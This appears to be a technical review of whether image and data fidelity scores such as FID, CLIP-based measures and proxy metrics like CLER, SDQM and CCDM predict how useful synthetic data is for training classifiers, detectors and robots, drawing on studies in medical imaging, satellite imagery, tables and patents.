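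They concluded from this that the IS and FID unfairly penalise generators that aren't GANs. The reconstructions show that the Inception network responds strongly to small traces of compression that hardly affect training. However, these traces explain only part of VQ-VAE-2's poor FID. Its generated images scored 38.05 and its reconstructions 8.69, so most of the distance must have come from what the model generated, not from how it decodes images.

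### Adding the images to real photographs

To test augmentation, Ravuri and Vinyals added generated images equal to 25%, 50% or 100% of the real training set. Training on real photographs alone gave a top-5 accuracy of 92.97%. Adding images generated at some of the lowest truncation settings raised it by about 0.2 points, and every other set of generated images lowered it. VQ-VAE-2 did better than BigGAN-deep as a replacement for the real data but worse as an addition to it.

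In this experiment, the IS would have been a better guide to augmentation than accuracy in the replacement test, because the least varied images had the highest IS and also worked best for augmentation. This is weak support for the IS, because accuracies differed by up to 0.4% when the researchers trained the same classifier on two hardware setups, so a gain of 0.2 points could be partly chance.

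In *Synthetic Data from Diffusion Models Improves ImageNet Classification*, Azizi, Kornblith and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Imagen, Google's text-to-image diffusion model, on ImageNet. Classifiers trained only on its 256-pixel images reached 64.96% accuracy. Images generated at 1,024 pixels gave 69.24%, even though the researchers shrank them to 256 pixels before training. Adding 1.2 million of the larger images to the real photographs improved all 12 classifier setups they tried, by between 0.29 and 1.78 percentage points.

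The amount of generated data also mattered. A ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 76.39% with real images alone to 78.12% with one generated image for every real one, but fell to 73.70% with nine for every real one. Some of the gain may come from the much larger collection of images that Imagen was trained on before fine-tuning. A comparison with real images retrieved from that collection would have tested this.

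### Where FID agreed with training results

The year before Ravuri and Vinyals published their test, Shmelkov and colleagues had found much better agreement on CIFAR-10. Their five generators came out in the same order by FID and by the accuracy of a classifier trained on their images:

| Generator | FID | Accuracy on real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| SNGAN | 11.8 | 82.2% |
| WGAN-GP, large | 14.1 | 79.5% |
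| WGAN-GP, small | 15.0 | 76.1% |
| DCGAN | 35.6 | 65.0% |
| PixelCNN++ | 119.5 | 34.0% |

Four of the five models were GANs, and the differences in FID were mostly large. FID agreed less well with classifier accuracy on harder data. On CIFAR-100, the small WGAN-GP had an FID of 20.6, not far behind the best GAN's 15.6, but a classifier trained on its images was right 5.4% of the time, against 45.0% for the best GAN. On ImageNet at 64 pixels, two GANs had FIDs of 34.4 and 35.8. A classifier trained on images from one was right 3% of the time, and a classifier trained on images from the other was right 0.1% of the time, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes.

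Azizi and colleagues found that the FID was a good guide for choosing settings within one generator. They varied the guidance of Imagen's first stage, which makes 64-pixel images, and generated 1.2 million images at each value. Both the FID and the accuracy of a classifier trained on the images were best at a guidance of 1.25. Across their experiments, the FID and accuracy were highly correlated, but the settings that improved accuracy lowered the IS.

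Their paper also lists results for earlier generators. Ordered by FID at 256 pixels, the fine-tuned Imagen came first (1.76), followed by CDM, an earlier diffusion model (4.88), BigGAN-deep (6.9) and VQ-VAE-2 (31.11). Ordered by accuracy, Imagen was again first (64.96%) and CDM second (63.02%), but VQ-VAE-2 was ahead of BigGAN-deep. The GAN therefore ranked higher on FID than on accuracy, which fits the finding by Stein and colleagues that FID tends to favour GANs over diffusion models, compared with human judgements of realism. With only four generators, it could also be a coincidence.

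The FID can still mislead about a single generator if its output is altered. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) reports that repainting generated images in the style of other pictures made their FID much worse. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, a classifier trained only on generated images was most accurate when 80% of them were repainted, even though that mix did not have the lowest FID. The classifier was most robust to corrupted photographs when all the generated images were repainted.

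The FID is a reasonable way to narrow down the settings of one generator, as long as the output is processed the same way for every setting. It is a poor way to choose between different kinds of generator, and even two GANs whose FIDs differ by only a few points may differ hugely in how useful their images are as training data.

### Text-to-image models from 2022 to 2025

Text-to-image models have improved greatly since Stable Diffusion appeared in 2022. Adamkiewicz and colleagues tested whether their images have also become better training data, using 13 openly available models released between 2022 and 2025. They picked 200 ImageNet classes at random and had each model generate 500 images per class, or 100,000 per model, from prompts that contained little more than the class name. They then trained a ResNet-50 on each model's images and tested it on real validation photographs of the same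 classes.

They repeated the experiment on detection and segmentation for some of the models. In detection, the classifier finds objects and draws boxes around them. The classifier's average precision (AP) ranges from 0 to 100 and is higher when it finds more objects and draws more accurate boxes. In segmentation, it outlines objects, and the score is the average overlap between its outlines and the correct ones. All scores in the table were measured on real images.

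| Training images | Released | Classification accuracy | Detection AP | Segmentation overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | | 73.0% | 20.2 | 75.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | October 2022 | 45.5% | 11.9 | 49.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | February 2024 | 39.4% | 11.0 | 40.2% |
| Flux-dev | August 2024 | 19.3% | 6.5 | 27.9% |
| Lumina 2.0 | January 2025 | 24.7% | 6.1 | 26.0% |
| Qwen-Image | August 2025 | 9.9% | 3.1 | 12.6% |

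The oldest model made the best training data on every task and the newest made the worst, but the decline wasn't steady. Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL, both from 2023, scored 30.5% on classification, well below Stable Diffusion 3.0, which came out a year later. Three other classifier designs, including two transformers, showed the same downward trend.

The classifier trained on Qwen-Image images was right on 97.9% of new images from the same model, compared with 79.6% for the classifier trained and tested on Stable Diffusion 1.5 images. So bad training runs don't explain the results. The difference in accuracy is consistent with newer models generating classes that are too neatly separated.

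The detection and segmentation results are only partly independent of the classification results, because the researchers reused the images from the classification experiment. Another model, SAM3, drew the boxes and outlines for both the generated images and the real test images. The detection and segmentation networks also started from weights trained on real ImageNet photographs. The scores show that the problem isn't specific to classifiers trained from scratch, but they don't come from a new set of images.

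### What the study says about image scores

Adamkiewicz and colleagues compared accuracy with two measures of how well an image follows its prompt, but didn't calculate the FID or IS. GenEval checks whether the requested objects appear in the right number, colour and position. CLIPScore measures how closely an image matches its text in CLIP's feature space. With class-name prompts, models that scored higher on either measure tended to make worse training data.

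The study therefore tests the wider belief that a generator whose images look better and follow instructions more closely will also make better training data. It is not evidence that a good FID predicts poor training data. The researchers assumed that newer models' images look better and didn't ask people to rate them. Neither GenEval nor CLIPScore compares generated images with real ones, so neither could have revealed a loss of variety.

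### Narrower images with weaker texture

Density and coverage did track the results. Adamkiewicz and colleagues calculated both with CLIP features from 100,000 images, and accuracy rose as coverage rose and density fell. Many of the models with low accuracy had high density and low coverage, a sign of support collapse. SDXL, Sana (2024) and Stable Diffusion 2.1 scored low on both, which suggests a broader shift away from real photographs. In the sample images, newer models tended to show one clearly visible object in the middle of the frame, against a plain or blurred background.

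More detailed prompts recovered some of the lost variety. The researchers asked GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI language model, to describe each real training photograph in two or three sentences, and added the description to the class name in the prompt. Coverage rose, density fell and accuracy improved, most of all for the models that had done badly with class names alone. With these captions, newer models made better training data than older ones.

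Someone without real photographs can't write captions this way, and the researchers call this method a best case. The captions also had to be varied. When the researchers used 100 captions per class instead of 500 and made five images from each, the models that had done well with captions, such as Qwen-Image, declined more than models that did well with class names.

To find out what was wrong with the images themselves, they removed different kinds of information from the real and generated images and measured the gap in accuracy each time:

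- They turned the images into depth maps, which keep shapes but remove colour and texture. The gap to real data shrank.
- They trained a classifier that looks only at patches of 9 × 9 pixels, so that it had to rely on texture. The gap was much larger.
- They filtered the images to keep only coarse variation or only fine detail. With coarse variation, performance was close to that on the full images, but with fine detail, the gap was larger.

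Captions improved shapes and coarse variation but hardly helped texture or fine detail. Prompts can change what is in a picture and how it is arranged, but apparently not how the generator renders surfaces.

Part of this weakness arises because most of the models work on a compressed version of an image and decode it at the end. When the researchers compressed and rebuilt the real photographs with the components of three models, classification accuracy fell only from 73.0% to about 70%, consistent with the VQ-VAE-2 reconstructions, which also trained nearly as good a classifier as the originals. But accuracy on fine detail alone fell from 51.6% to about 37%. It was almost the same for Stable Diffusion 1.5 (37.6%) and Flux (37.7%), so compression can't explain why newer models did worse than older ones.

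### Open models, low guidance and one main task

The study covers only openly available models and a 200-class subset of ImageNet. The researchers say the trend might differ for larger training sets, other tasks or closed models. They also chose the final version of each classifier by its performance on generated validation images, which may have made the synthetic results slightly worse than with a real validation set.

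The guidance setting is a bigger concern. The study used a low value of 2.0 for every model because strong guidance reduces variety. That value may have suited some models better than others, and a user who generates images with stronger guidance may get worse training data than the study did.

Bartkowiak, Michels and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Useful*, studied guidance directly. They worked with distilled generators, which make an image in a few steps by imitating a slower model. In the 2026 study of 13 models, the three distilled ones had all trained worse classifiers than the full versions. SDXL, for example, fell from 30.5% to 10.3%. Bartkowiak and colleagues trained classifiers on all 1,000 ImageNet classes with 1,281 images per class, and the released distilled models again did badly:

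| Generator | FLUX.2-klein | SD-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled model as released | 8.4% | 12.7% |
| Distilled model with a corrected first step | 34.2% | 32.1% |
| Slower original model without guidance | 37.2% | 44.1% |

When they applied guidance only to the early steps or only to the late steps, guidance in the early steps caused much of the loss. Early steps settle an image's overall composition, so strong guidance there would plausibly reduce variety. Their correction is a small add-on that changes only the first step, so that its result is close to what the slower model would produce after several steps without guidance. The distilled model then finishes the image as usual. On a 100-class version of the task, the corrected FLUX.2-klein reached 43.2% when the slower model ran without guidance, but only 20.1% when the slower model ran with a guidance of 4.

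These results also make the decline across generations harder to interpret. Without guidance, the slower version of FLUX.2-klein reached 48.1% on a 200-class test, slightly above the 45.7% of the older Stable Diffusion 2.1, on which SD-Turbo is based. On all 1,000 classes, the older model led by 44.1% to 37.2%. Two models are too few to settle the matter, but the results suggest that some of the decline comes from how people run the newer models, not from the models themselves. Anyone considering a text-to-image model for training data should test it at several guidance values, including no guidance, before rejecting it.

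## How the scores compared with task results in medicine, satellite imaging and other fields

On ImageNet, FID could help researchers tune one generator but not choose between different kinds. Researchers have since made similar comparisons with eye scans, satellite images, tabular records, patents and simulated people. Most found that fidelity scores were poor guides to usefulness, though some scores worked.

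### Rank correlation

Someone choosing between generators needs a metric that ranks them in the right order. Kendall's τ (tau) measures how well a metric does this. It is the share of generator pairs that two measures, such as FID and accuracy, order the same way, minus the share they order in opposite ways. It ranges from −1 to 1 and is close to 0 when the two rankings are unrelated.

Suppose four generators have FIDs of 10, 20, 30 and 40, and classifiers trained on their images reach accuracies of 80%, 82%, 75% and 70%. A higher FID goes with higher accuracy in one of the six pairs of generators and with lower accuracy in the other five, so Kendall's τ is (1 − 5)/6 = −0.67. The ideal value is −1, because a low FID and a high accuracy are both good. A value of 1 would mean that a lower FID always went with lower accuracy.

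Unlike ordinary correlation, τ doesn't assume a linear relationship between the two measures. But it doesn't take into account the size of the differences, so ranking two nearly equal generators in the wrong order counts as much as ranking the worst above the best.

The significance test on τ is also unreliable when a study compares few generators. Seven generators make 21 pairs, and τ is significant at the usual 5% level only if at least 18 pairs point the same way. A metric that orders four pairs in five correctly would average about 17, so a study of seven generators could easily fail to detect its relationship with task results.

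### Seven metrics and 24 retinal generators

Wu and colleagues found the FID a poor guide to usefulness in retinal imaging, even though they had defended it against the complaint that its features aren't Gaussian. They compared 24 versions of three generators on two tasks.

The first task was detecting glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve, in photographs of the back of the eye. The training set had 2,616 photographs showing glaucoma that needed referral and 78,537 that did not. Each generator version added 75,921 glaucoma images to make the classes equal. The team trained two classifiers on the enlarged set and averaged their F1 scores for the glaucoma class on real photographs. Ten of the generator versions were snapshots of StyleGAN3, a GAN, at different stages of training, and seven were Medfusion, a medical diffusion model, run with between 5 and 250 steps.

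The second task was outlining three layers of tissue in cross-sectional scans of the retina. Seven versions of another diffusion model each made 200 labelled scans for training. The team measured the results with the Dice score, a measure of overlap between the predicted and correct outlines.

The table gives Kendall's τ between each metric and the task score. RETFound is a network trained on retinal images. FLD compares mixtures of Gaussians fitted to DINOv2 features, and Clean-FID is FID with standardised resizing.

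| Metric | StyleGAN3, glaucoma | Medfusion, glaucoma | Diffusion model, layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID | 0.69 | −0.24 | −0.14 |
| Clean-FID | 0.69 | −0.24 | −0.14 |
| Fréchet distance with CLIP | 0.69 | −0.33 | −0.14 |
| Fréchet distance with RETFound | 0.64 | −0.24 | −0.24 |
| KID | 0.69 | −0.24 | −0.14 |
| CMMD | 0.69 | −0.25 | −0.05 |
| FLD | 0.69 | −0.43 | −0.33 |

For StyleGAN3, a statistically significant τ of 0.69 means that the version with the better FID trained the worse classifier in 38 of 45 pairs. FID improved from 176 to 17 over the ten versions, so a developer who kept the version with the lowest FID would have chosen badly.

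The results for the two diffusion models are much less informative. All their correlations have the right sign, but none is significant. FLD did best, putting 15 of 21 Medfusion pairs in the right order, but 18 were needed for significance. Three of the seven Medfusion versions had almost the same FID, between 67.8 and 68.9, so their order was largely chance. For the layer task, the team calculated the metrics against only 50 real scans, far too few for a reliable FID.

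The metrics mostly agreed with one another. The team calculated τ between every two metrics for each generator, and 62 of the 63 values were above 0.5. Six of the seven metrics put the StyleGAN3 versions in the same order, so the first column of the table is close to a single result. A report that shows the FID, KID and CMMD all improving over a training run therefore offers little more evidence than the FID alone. The network trained on retinal images didn't help either.

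Wu and colleagues suggest possible reasons why StyleGAN3's better-scoring images were worse for training. The images may have varied too little, included too few difficult cases or not matched their labels. Wrong labels seem unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a classifier trained on real photographs recognised glaucoma in 93.2% of StyleGAN3's images. The generator may also have increasingly copied its 2,616 training photographs. Or the classifiers could have learned to tell generated images from real ones, since about 97% of the glaucoma images were generated and all the images without glaucoma were real.

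### Adding satellite images and replacing them

Çağlar and Temizel (2026), in *Benchmarking the Alignment of Data-Quality Metrics, Human Judgment and Land-Cover Segmentation Performance*, used 80,192 satellite images of Türkiye to train networks that label each pixel as one of seven types of land. They tested real and generated training sets, alone and combined, and averaged the F1 scores of six networks on real test images. They also asked people to rate the images' realism from 1 to 5, and kept the answers of 88 participants.

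| Training images | FID | Human rating | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 2.1 | 3.54 | 76.5 |
| Real and StyleGAN3 | 12.1 | 3.49 | 77.7 |
| Real, StyleGAN3 and U-Net GAN | 13.2 | 3.31 | 77.2 |
| Real and U-Net GAN | 21.3 | 3.25 | 77.6 |
| StyleGAN3, varied subset | 16.7 | 3.28 | 74.8 |
| StyleGAN3 | 16.9 | 3.43 | 73.2 |
| U-Net GAN | 72.2 | 2.96 | 54.3 |

Adding the U-Net GAN's images raised the FID from 2.1 to 21.3, but F1 also rose, from 76.5 to 77.6. Çağlar and Temizel conclude that usefulness is largely independent of the FID. The gain is small, since the F1 scores had a spread of 0.4 to 0.7. The comparison is also a poor test of the FID, because adding generated images to real ones will nearly always move the set further from the real data and so worsen the FID.

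A fairer test of the FID is whether it shows which generated images to add. It didn't here, because the three combined sets had practically the same F1 despite FIDs from 12.1 to 21.3. When generated images replaced the real ones, however, the FID ranked all the sets in the same order as F1. The difference between the two StyleGAN3 sets is too small to mean much, but both differ greatly from the U-Net GAN set on both measures.

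The human ratings predicted task results no better. Participants rated StyleGAN3's images as more realistic than real satellite images of Europe, which scored 3.32. They also rated real images of South Korea as more realistic than real images of California and Nevada (3.42 against 3.09), but networks trained on European images did worse in South Korea, with an F1 of 58.3 against 66.2 in California and Nevada. The FID ranked the two regions correctly, with a distance from Europe of 41.6 for South Korea and 20.4 for California and Nevada. It measures resemblance to the training region, which matters more for this test than whether an image looks real.

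In Çağlar and Temizel's study, rotating real test images by up to 45 degrees, with small shifts and changes of scale, also raised their FID from 2.1 to 36.5, more than twice StyleGAN3's score. Satellite images have no natural right way up, and participants still matched 94% of the rotated images to the originals. Çağlar and Temizel suspect that the Inception network is sensitive to direction. Blank corners left by the rotation could also have contributed.

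### Better scores for worse training data

A generator can get a good score by reproducing something that the classifier should not learn. *The Beauty or the Beast* (Xing, Nan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from a collection of children's chest X-rays, some showing pneumonia. Most of the X-rays of healthy children had a letter R in about the same place, so a classifier could rely on the letter instead of the lungs. StyleGAN2 reproduced the letter, while a latent diffusion model, which works on compressed images, did not reproduce it properly.

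Researchers trained classifiers on generated X-rays, then adjusted only the last layer using half of the real ones. The classifier trained on StyleGAN2's images was 1.8 points more accurate than one trained on real X-rays, and the one trained on the diffusion model's images was 0.8 points less accurate. When the researchers cropped out the letters on the X-rays and repeated the experiment, the StyleGAN2 classifier was 13.3 points less accurate than the one trained on real X-rays, while the diffusion model's result hardly changed.

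Xing and colleagues also added generated images to the cropped real ones. The diffusion model raised accuracy by 8.0 points with an FID of 39.1, while StyleGAN2 raised it by 1.4 points with an FID of 14.1. StyleGAN2 also had much better precision (0.77 against 0.17) and recall (0.31 against 0.01), so choosing by these separate measures of fidelity and coverage would also have led to the wrong generator. Ordinary distortions of the real images raised accuracy by 6.4 points. These gains are uncertain because the team chose the best version of each classifier using only 16 validation X-rays. The letter's results also don't show why the diffusion model's images helped more after cropping.

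A generator can also become a better source of training data while its FID gets worse. Arroyo Galende, Almodóvar and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Lunch for Synthetic Images under Data Scarcity Conditions*, trained three kinds of generator on ten images per class. To protect privacy, they added random noise to the training updates, which limits how much the generator can learn from any one image. They trained classifiers only on generated images and tested them on real ones, using three random seeds for each setting.

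On handwritten digits, a GAN trained without noise kept making the same few images. Its FID was 50.0, and the classifier's accuracy was about 40%. With a moderate amount of noise, the FID worsened to 81.6, but accuracy rose to about 50%. The noise had probably stopped the discriminator from memorising its 100 training digits, so the generator made more varied but less clear images. Variety mattered more than clarity for the classifier, as it had when Ravuri and Vinyals varied BigGAN-deep's truncation.

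Without noise, a variational autoencoder had an FID of about 50 on two sets of small medical images. A classifier trained on its images reached about 60% accuracy on abdominal scans in 11 classes. On retinal scans in four classes, the classifier did little better than guessing, as did those trained on the other two generators' images. The same FID can therefore go with very different accuracy on different tasks, even with the same kind of generator and the same number of training images per class.

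In *Metrics that Matter*, Deo, Jia and colleagues (2025) ran an already trained segmentation network on generated brain scans. The metrics ranked a variational autoencoder, a GAN and a diffusion model differently from the segmentation results. Nearly all the metrics were also insensitive to small anatomical changes such as distorted tumour boundaries. These findings are more relevant to test data than to training data, because the study didn't train a network on the generated scans.

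### Tables and patents

Researchers can compare the columns of tables directly, without an image network. That removes one source of error, but the scores still predict usefulness poorly. *On Population Fidelity as an Estimator* (Florean, Forsman and Herold, 2024) compared nine measures of how closely a synthetic table resembles the original with the F1 scores of classifiers trained on the synthetic table. The two most consistent were cluster analysis, which checks whether groups of similar records mix real and synthetic ones, and cross-classification, which checks whether the columns predict one another equally well in both tables. Even these correlated at most moderately with F1, and the correlation varied considerably between datasets. Florean and colleagues think the measures may still show trends among synthetic tables made from the same original.

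A fidelity score can also be too coarse to separate candidate datasets. In the benchmark *Reimagining Synthetic Tabular Data Generation through Data-Centric AI* (2023), four ways of preparing the data all had a statistical fidelity of 0.996 or 0.997, out of a maximum of 1. The resulting classifiers had AUCs from 0.728 to 0.749, compared with 0.775 with real data. *A Survey on Deep Learning Approaches for Tabular Data Generation* (2025) cites this benchmark when it calls fidelity a poor predictor of task performance. It still considers fidelity crucial for releasing census data or modelling an economy, where the purpose of the data is to provide accurate statistics.

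The amount of generated data can hide a real relationship between a score and task performance, or create a false one. *When Does Synthetic Patent Data Help?* (2026) compared the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between real and generated patents with the change in a classifier's performance. Across all 56 conditions, the correlation was 0.07. In some conditions, a worse MMD went with better performance because the sets with the worst MMD also contained 50 to 70 times as many patents. Once every set was large enough, a better MMD went with better performance.

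*Auditing Metrics for Synthetic Data Utility* (2026) tested metrics on 21 variants of synthetic images, and the ranking of the metrics changed when the researchers left out one family of variants. A metric that ranks first in such a study may therefore not rank first on a buyer's data.

### Simulated people for training robots

Robots often learn to work with people by practising with simulated ones. Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, tested whether the simulations that best match real human behaviour are also the best for training robots. They built eight models of motorway drivers and six of people handing over an object. For each model, they trained a robot's control program with three random seeds, then measured its average reward with all the models of that task, which they had rebuilt from separate human data.

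They judged each metric by its regret. Regret is the reward lost by choosing the model the metric ranks highest instead of the best model, divided by the difference in reward between the best and worst models. It is 0 if the metric ranks the best model highest and 1 if it ranks the worst model highest.

In the handover task, the Fréchet distance had a regret of 1 in all 14 settings, which used different features to describe the movements. Because only six models were available, these results amount to one repeated mistake, but changing the features never corrected it. For driving, its regret ranged from 0 to 0.85 depending on the features. Density's regret was never above 0.07 on the handover task, but with learned features it mostly did badly on driving. Some measures of single quantities, such as the distance between cars, picked the best model, but Jiang and colleagues point out that nobody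 could have known in advance which quantity to use.

Training under the test conditions didn't guarantee the best result either. A driving program trained with one standard model of human drivers earned an average reward of 26.9 when tested with the same kind of model. Programs trained with five other models did better in that test, though three of those models were unrealistic and had crashed in 45% to 63% of their own simulations. Jiang and colleagues suggest that difficult behaviour may make the driving program more robust, as long as the behaviour has some structure. Two models that moved at random crashed even more often, and training with them gave poor results.

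### When fidelity scores did predict usefulness

The clearest positive result comes from retinal scans of people with diabetes. In *Efficacy of Image Similarity as a Metric*, Wallace, Heng and colleagues (2025) trained versions of a GAN on 650 scans, then combined the generated images with those scans to train a network that outlines fluid in the retina. They trained the network at least 30 times for each generated set, far more than most studies do. Sets with a very high FID hardly helped, and sets with a lower FID gave larger and steadier gains.

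The trend did not hold at the lowest FIDs. The best-fitting curve rises and then falls, peaking at an FID between about 93 and 109, depending on how many images the team added. At an FID of 57.5, one of the lowest in the study, the curve for the largest number of added images predicts little more than half of the maximum gain. Wallace and colleagues think the GAN was probably copying its few training scans, which would improve its FID but give the network less to learn. They describe the evidence for the shape of the curve as far from definitive.

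Several of the other studies also contain comparisons in which the FID worked. The table sets them beside the failures.

| Images | Use | What varied | FID range | Did a better FID mean better results? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Replacement | Generated set | 17–72 | Yes |
| Abdominal scans | Replacement | Kind of generator | 50–175 | Yes |
| Digits, autoencoder | Replacement | Privacy noise | 28–169 | Yes |
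| Digits, GAN | Replacement | Privacy noise | 50–95 | No, the reverse up to moderate noise |
| Tissue samples | Augmentation | Kind of generator | 63–202 | Yes |
| Retinal fluid scans | Augmentation | Version of one GAN | 58–257 | Yes, down to about 100 |
| Cropped chest X-rays | Augmentation | Kind of generator | 14–82 | No |
| Glaucoma photographs | Augmentation | Stage of GAN training | 17–176 | No, the reverse |

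Most of the cases where the scores agreed with task results involved large differences between sets, at least one of which was very poor. In the tissue study, also by Xing and colleagues, images from the generator with an FID of 202 lowered accuracy by 5.7 points, while images from the one with an FID of 63 raised it by 3.6. A fidelity score can help reject bad images, but it is much less reliable for choosing between adequate ones.

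It also helps if the sets are the same size and come from the same real data, and if the score improves because the images get better, not because the generator copies real images or repeats itself. FID is no use for comparing generated images with ordinary distortions of real ones. In the tissue study, flipped, rotated and recoloured real images had an FID of 186 and raised accuracy by 4.1 points, slightly more than the best generator. In the fluid study, mirror images of the scans had an FID of only 13.6, but the generated images generally helped more than such distortions.

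In these studies, the scores matched task results somewhat better when generated images replaced real training images than when they were added to them, perhaps because the classifier then learns only from generated images. But there are too few comparisons to establish this, and most come from small experiments.

The glaucoma result is the hardest to explain. The versions had a wide range of FIDs and came from one generator, with sets of equal size and the same real data, yet FID ranked them in almost the reverse order of their task results. One difference from the fluid study is the proportion of generated data. Wu and colleagues added about 29 generated glaucoma images for every real one, while Wallace and colleagues never added more generated scans than they had real ones. Neither group tested the other's proportions, so anyone planning to fill a rare class mostly with generated images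 should test several amounts on the task itself.

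## Cheaper measures built to predict usefulness

Testing every candidate dataset on the task takes a lot of computing. In *Training-Free Metrics for Synthetic Object Detection Data* (Nam, Yeo and Kim, 2026), training one object detector took an average of 1.3 hours on a fast processor, or about 26 hours to train one on each of 20 candidate datasets. Several teams have therefore designed proxies, which are scores that take less computing and are meant to rank datasets in the same order as the task would.

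In *SynQuE*, Chen and Zhong (2025) study how to rank synthetic datasets using only the datasets themselves and a small unlabeled sample of real data, without training the downstream model. For one of the scores they tested, they train a simple classifier to tell real items from synthetic ones and treat more mistakes as a sign of higher quality. They justify this with a theorem that bounds a model's error on real data by its error on the training data plus a term for how far apart the two sets are. But a dataset with a higher bound can still produce a better model, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the score ranks datasets correctly.

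The scores helped in practice. On a task that turns questions into database queries, training on the three top-scoring datasets gave an average accuracy of 38.4%, compared with 30.4% for datasets chosen indiscriminately. The most useful score varied by task, and the scores were less reliable for synthetic images.

### CLER: class averages as a classifier

Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Analyzing Generative Data for Visual Recognition*, designed the CLER score for classification. It needs both generated and real images with class labels.

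1. Pass the generated images through CLIP and average the features of each class. The average is the class's centre.
2. Pass the real images through CLIP.
3. Assign each real image to the class whose centre it most resembles.
4. CLER is the share of real images assigned to the right class.

This is a very simple version of training on synthetic data and testing on real data, with averaging in place of training.

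Li and colleagues generated 100 images per class for 18 datasets and compared CLER with the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on the CLIP features of the same images. CLER tracked accuracy closely, while FID showed no clear relationship to it. They showed this in plots and gave no correlation coefficients.

However, the comparison was between datasets, not between different sets of images for one task. With the same simple prompt, Stable Diffusion's images had a CLER of 85.2 on CIFAR-10 and 15.1 on types of aircraft, which are much harder to tell apart. Any score that reflects a dataset's difficulty would do well in this test. Choosing between two sets of aircraft images requires a test that keeps the task the same and changes only the images.

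CLER also does not measure variety within a class. If a hospital replaced its varied generated tumour scans with copies of one scan whose features matched their average, the score would not change. Li and colleagues say CLER still needs testing as a predictor of the accuracy of fully fine-tuned models.

### SDQM: a short training run and a fitted formula

Zenith, Zumbrun and colleagues (2025) built SDQM, a score for synthetic object-detection data, and tested it on simulated images of aircraft, metal parts and vehicles. The score combines measures of coverage, brightness, and object size and position with a signal from training. For that signal, they measure the uncertainty of a small pretrained detector, YOLO11n, on real images before and after training it for ten passes through the synthetic data. The drop in uncertainty shows how much the detector learned from the synthetic data.

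A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, then predicts the detector's mAP50 from these measurements. mAP50 is a detection accuracy score from 0 to 1 that counts a predicted box as correct if it overlaps the true one by at least half. The team fitted the forest on many subsets of the data and checked it on others.

The predictions had an ordinary (Pearson) correlation of 0.87 with the measured mAP50. The best competing metric in the paper's table, a coverage measure called β-recall, reached 0.59. The paper doesn't report a correlation for FID. The comparison also favoured SDQM, because it was the only metric fitted to the results it was supposed to predict. Rankings matter more for choosing between datasets, and SDQM's Spearman correlation, which compares rankings and is 1 when they match exactly, was lower, at 0.68.

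A more basic problem with the test is that SDQM includes a training run much like the one whose result it predicts, since the mAP50 values also came from training YOLO11n for ten passes. Zenith and colleagues report that the score takes 6 minutes and 21 seconds, while 500 passes of training take more than 11 hours. At that rate, a developer could get the ten-pass result directly in about 13 minutes, about twice as long as SDQM takes. Neither the SDQM score nor the ten-pass result shows whether the ranking would hold after full training.

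### CCDM: comparing like with like

Object detection needs realistic images with the right mix of contents, such as crowded and empty scenes. Nam and colleagues' Conditional-Composition Domain Match (CCDM) score compares generated images with real ones of similar composition. It needs a labelled candidate set and a reference set of real images from the setting where the detector will work.

1. Record the number of objects in each image, their average size and the most common class.
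2. Sort both sets into groups. The coarse version has 12 groups, from three ranges of object count and four of size. The finer version also splits them by class.
3. Choose an ordinary distance between sets of features, such as the FID or the MMD, and calculate it within each group that has at least four real and four generated images.
4. Average these distances, weighting each group by its share of the real images.
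5. Measure how much the group proportions differ between the two sets with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when they match. Multiply it by the ordinary distance between the whole sets, and add the result.

Suppose half the real images show one object and half are crowded, while 90% of the candidate images show one object. If the distance is 0.02 for single-object images and 0.04 for crowded ones, the average is 0.03. The divergence is about 0.10 (using natural logarithms). Multiplying it by an overall distance of 0.05 gives a penalty of 0.005, and adding that to the average gives a score of 0.035.

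Suppose the candidate has no crowded images. The crowded group drops out of the average, which falls to 0.02. The penalty rises only to 0.011, so the score is 0.031, which is better than before. The overall distance would probably rise too, but it would have to reach about 0.07 to cancel the improvement. A generator can therefore improve its score by leaving out a kind of scene that it makes badly.

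### How well CCDM ranked the candidates

Nam and colleagues made 18 generated sets for COCO and 18 for VisDrone, a collection of drone photographs. They used one generator per dataset and varied its training stage, guidance and number of steps. They added two sets of real images for COCO and one for VisDrone, then trained a YOLOv8 detector on each set. The table gives the Spearman correlation between each score and detection accuracy, with the sign set so that 1 is ideal.

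| Score | COCO | VisDrone |
|---|---|---|
| FID | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| KID | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| CCDM version that did best on COCO | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| CCDM version that did best on VisDrone | 0.53 | 0.96 |

The headline results, 0.98 and 0.96, come from different versions of CCDM, chosen from 32 candidates after the detectors had been trained. A developer who picked the best version on one dataset and used it on the other would have done worse than with the FID. The best version also changed when the team repeated the COCO test with three other detectors.

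The FID did well here because all the generated sets in each test came from one generator and had the same size and composition, the conditions in which it worked on ImageNet. The test was also fairly easy. On COCO, every set with a guidance of 1 trained a better detector than every set with a guidance of 3, and those beat every set with a guidance of 5. A score that put the real sets first and sorted the others by guidance, with random order inside each group, would average about 0.92, which is below CCDM's 0.98 but slightly above the FID's 0.91.

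The team also chose one version of CCDM in advance and tested it on sets they had deliberately skewed, for example by choosing mostly crowded images. They trained a detector on each set. The last column shows a score that uses only the labels.

| Source of the sets | FID | CCDM | Labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, real images | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| COCO, generated images | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
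| Open Images (varied photographs) | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| NuImages (driving scenes) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.59 |

CCDM's advantage over the FID was at most 0.04. Over three rebuilds of the generated COCO test with different random seeds, CCDM averaged 0.847 and the FID averaged 0.834, each with a spread of nearly 0.03.

CCDM is more clearly useful for catching faulty labels. The team removed the labels of the rarest classes from 30,000 generated images, cutting the number of classes from 80 to 10. Detection accuracy fell from 0.325 to 0.031. The FID stayed at 11.81 because the images hadn't changed, while CCDM rose from 0.0113 to 0.0158. Counting the labels in each class would have revealed the same fault with almost no computation.

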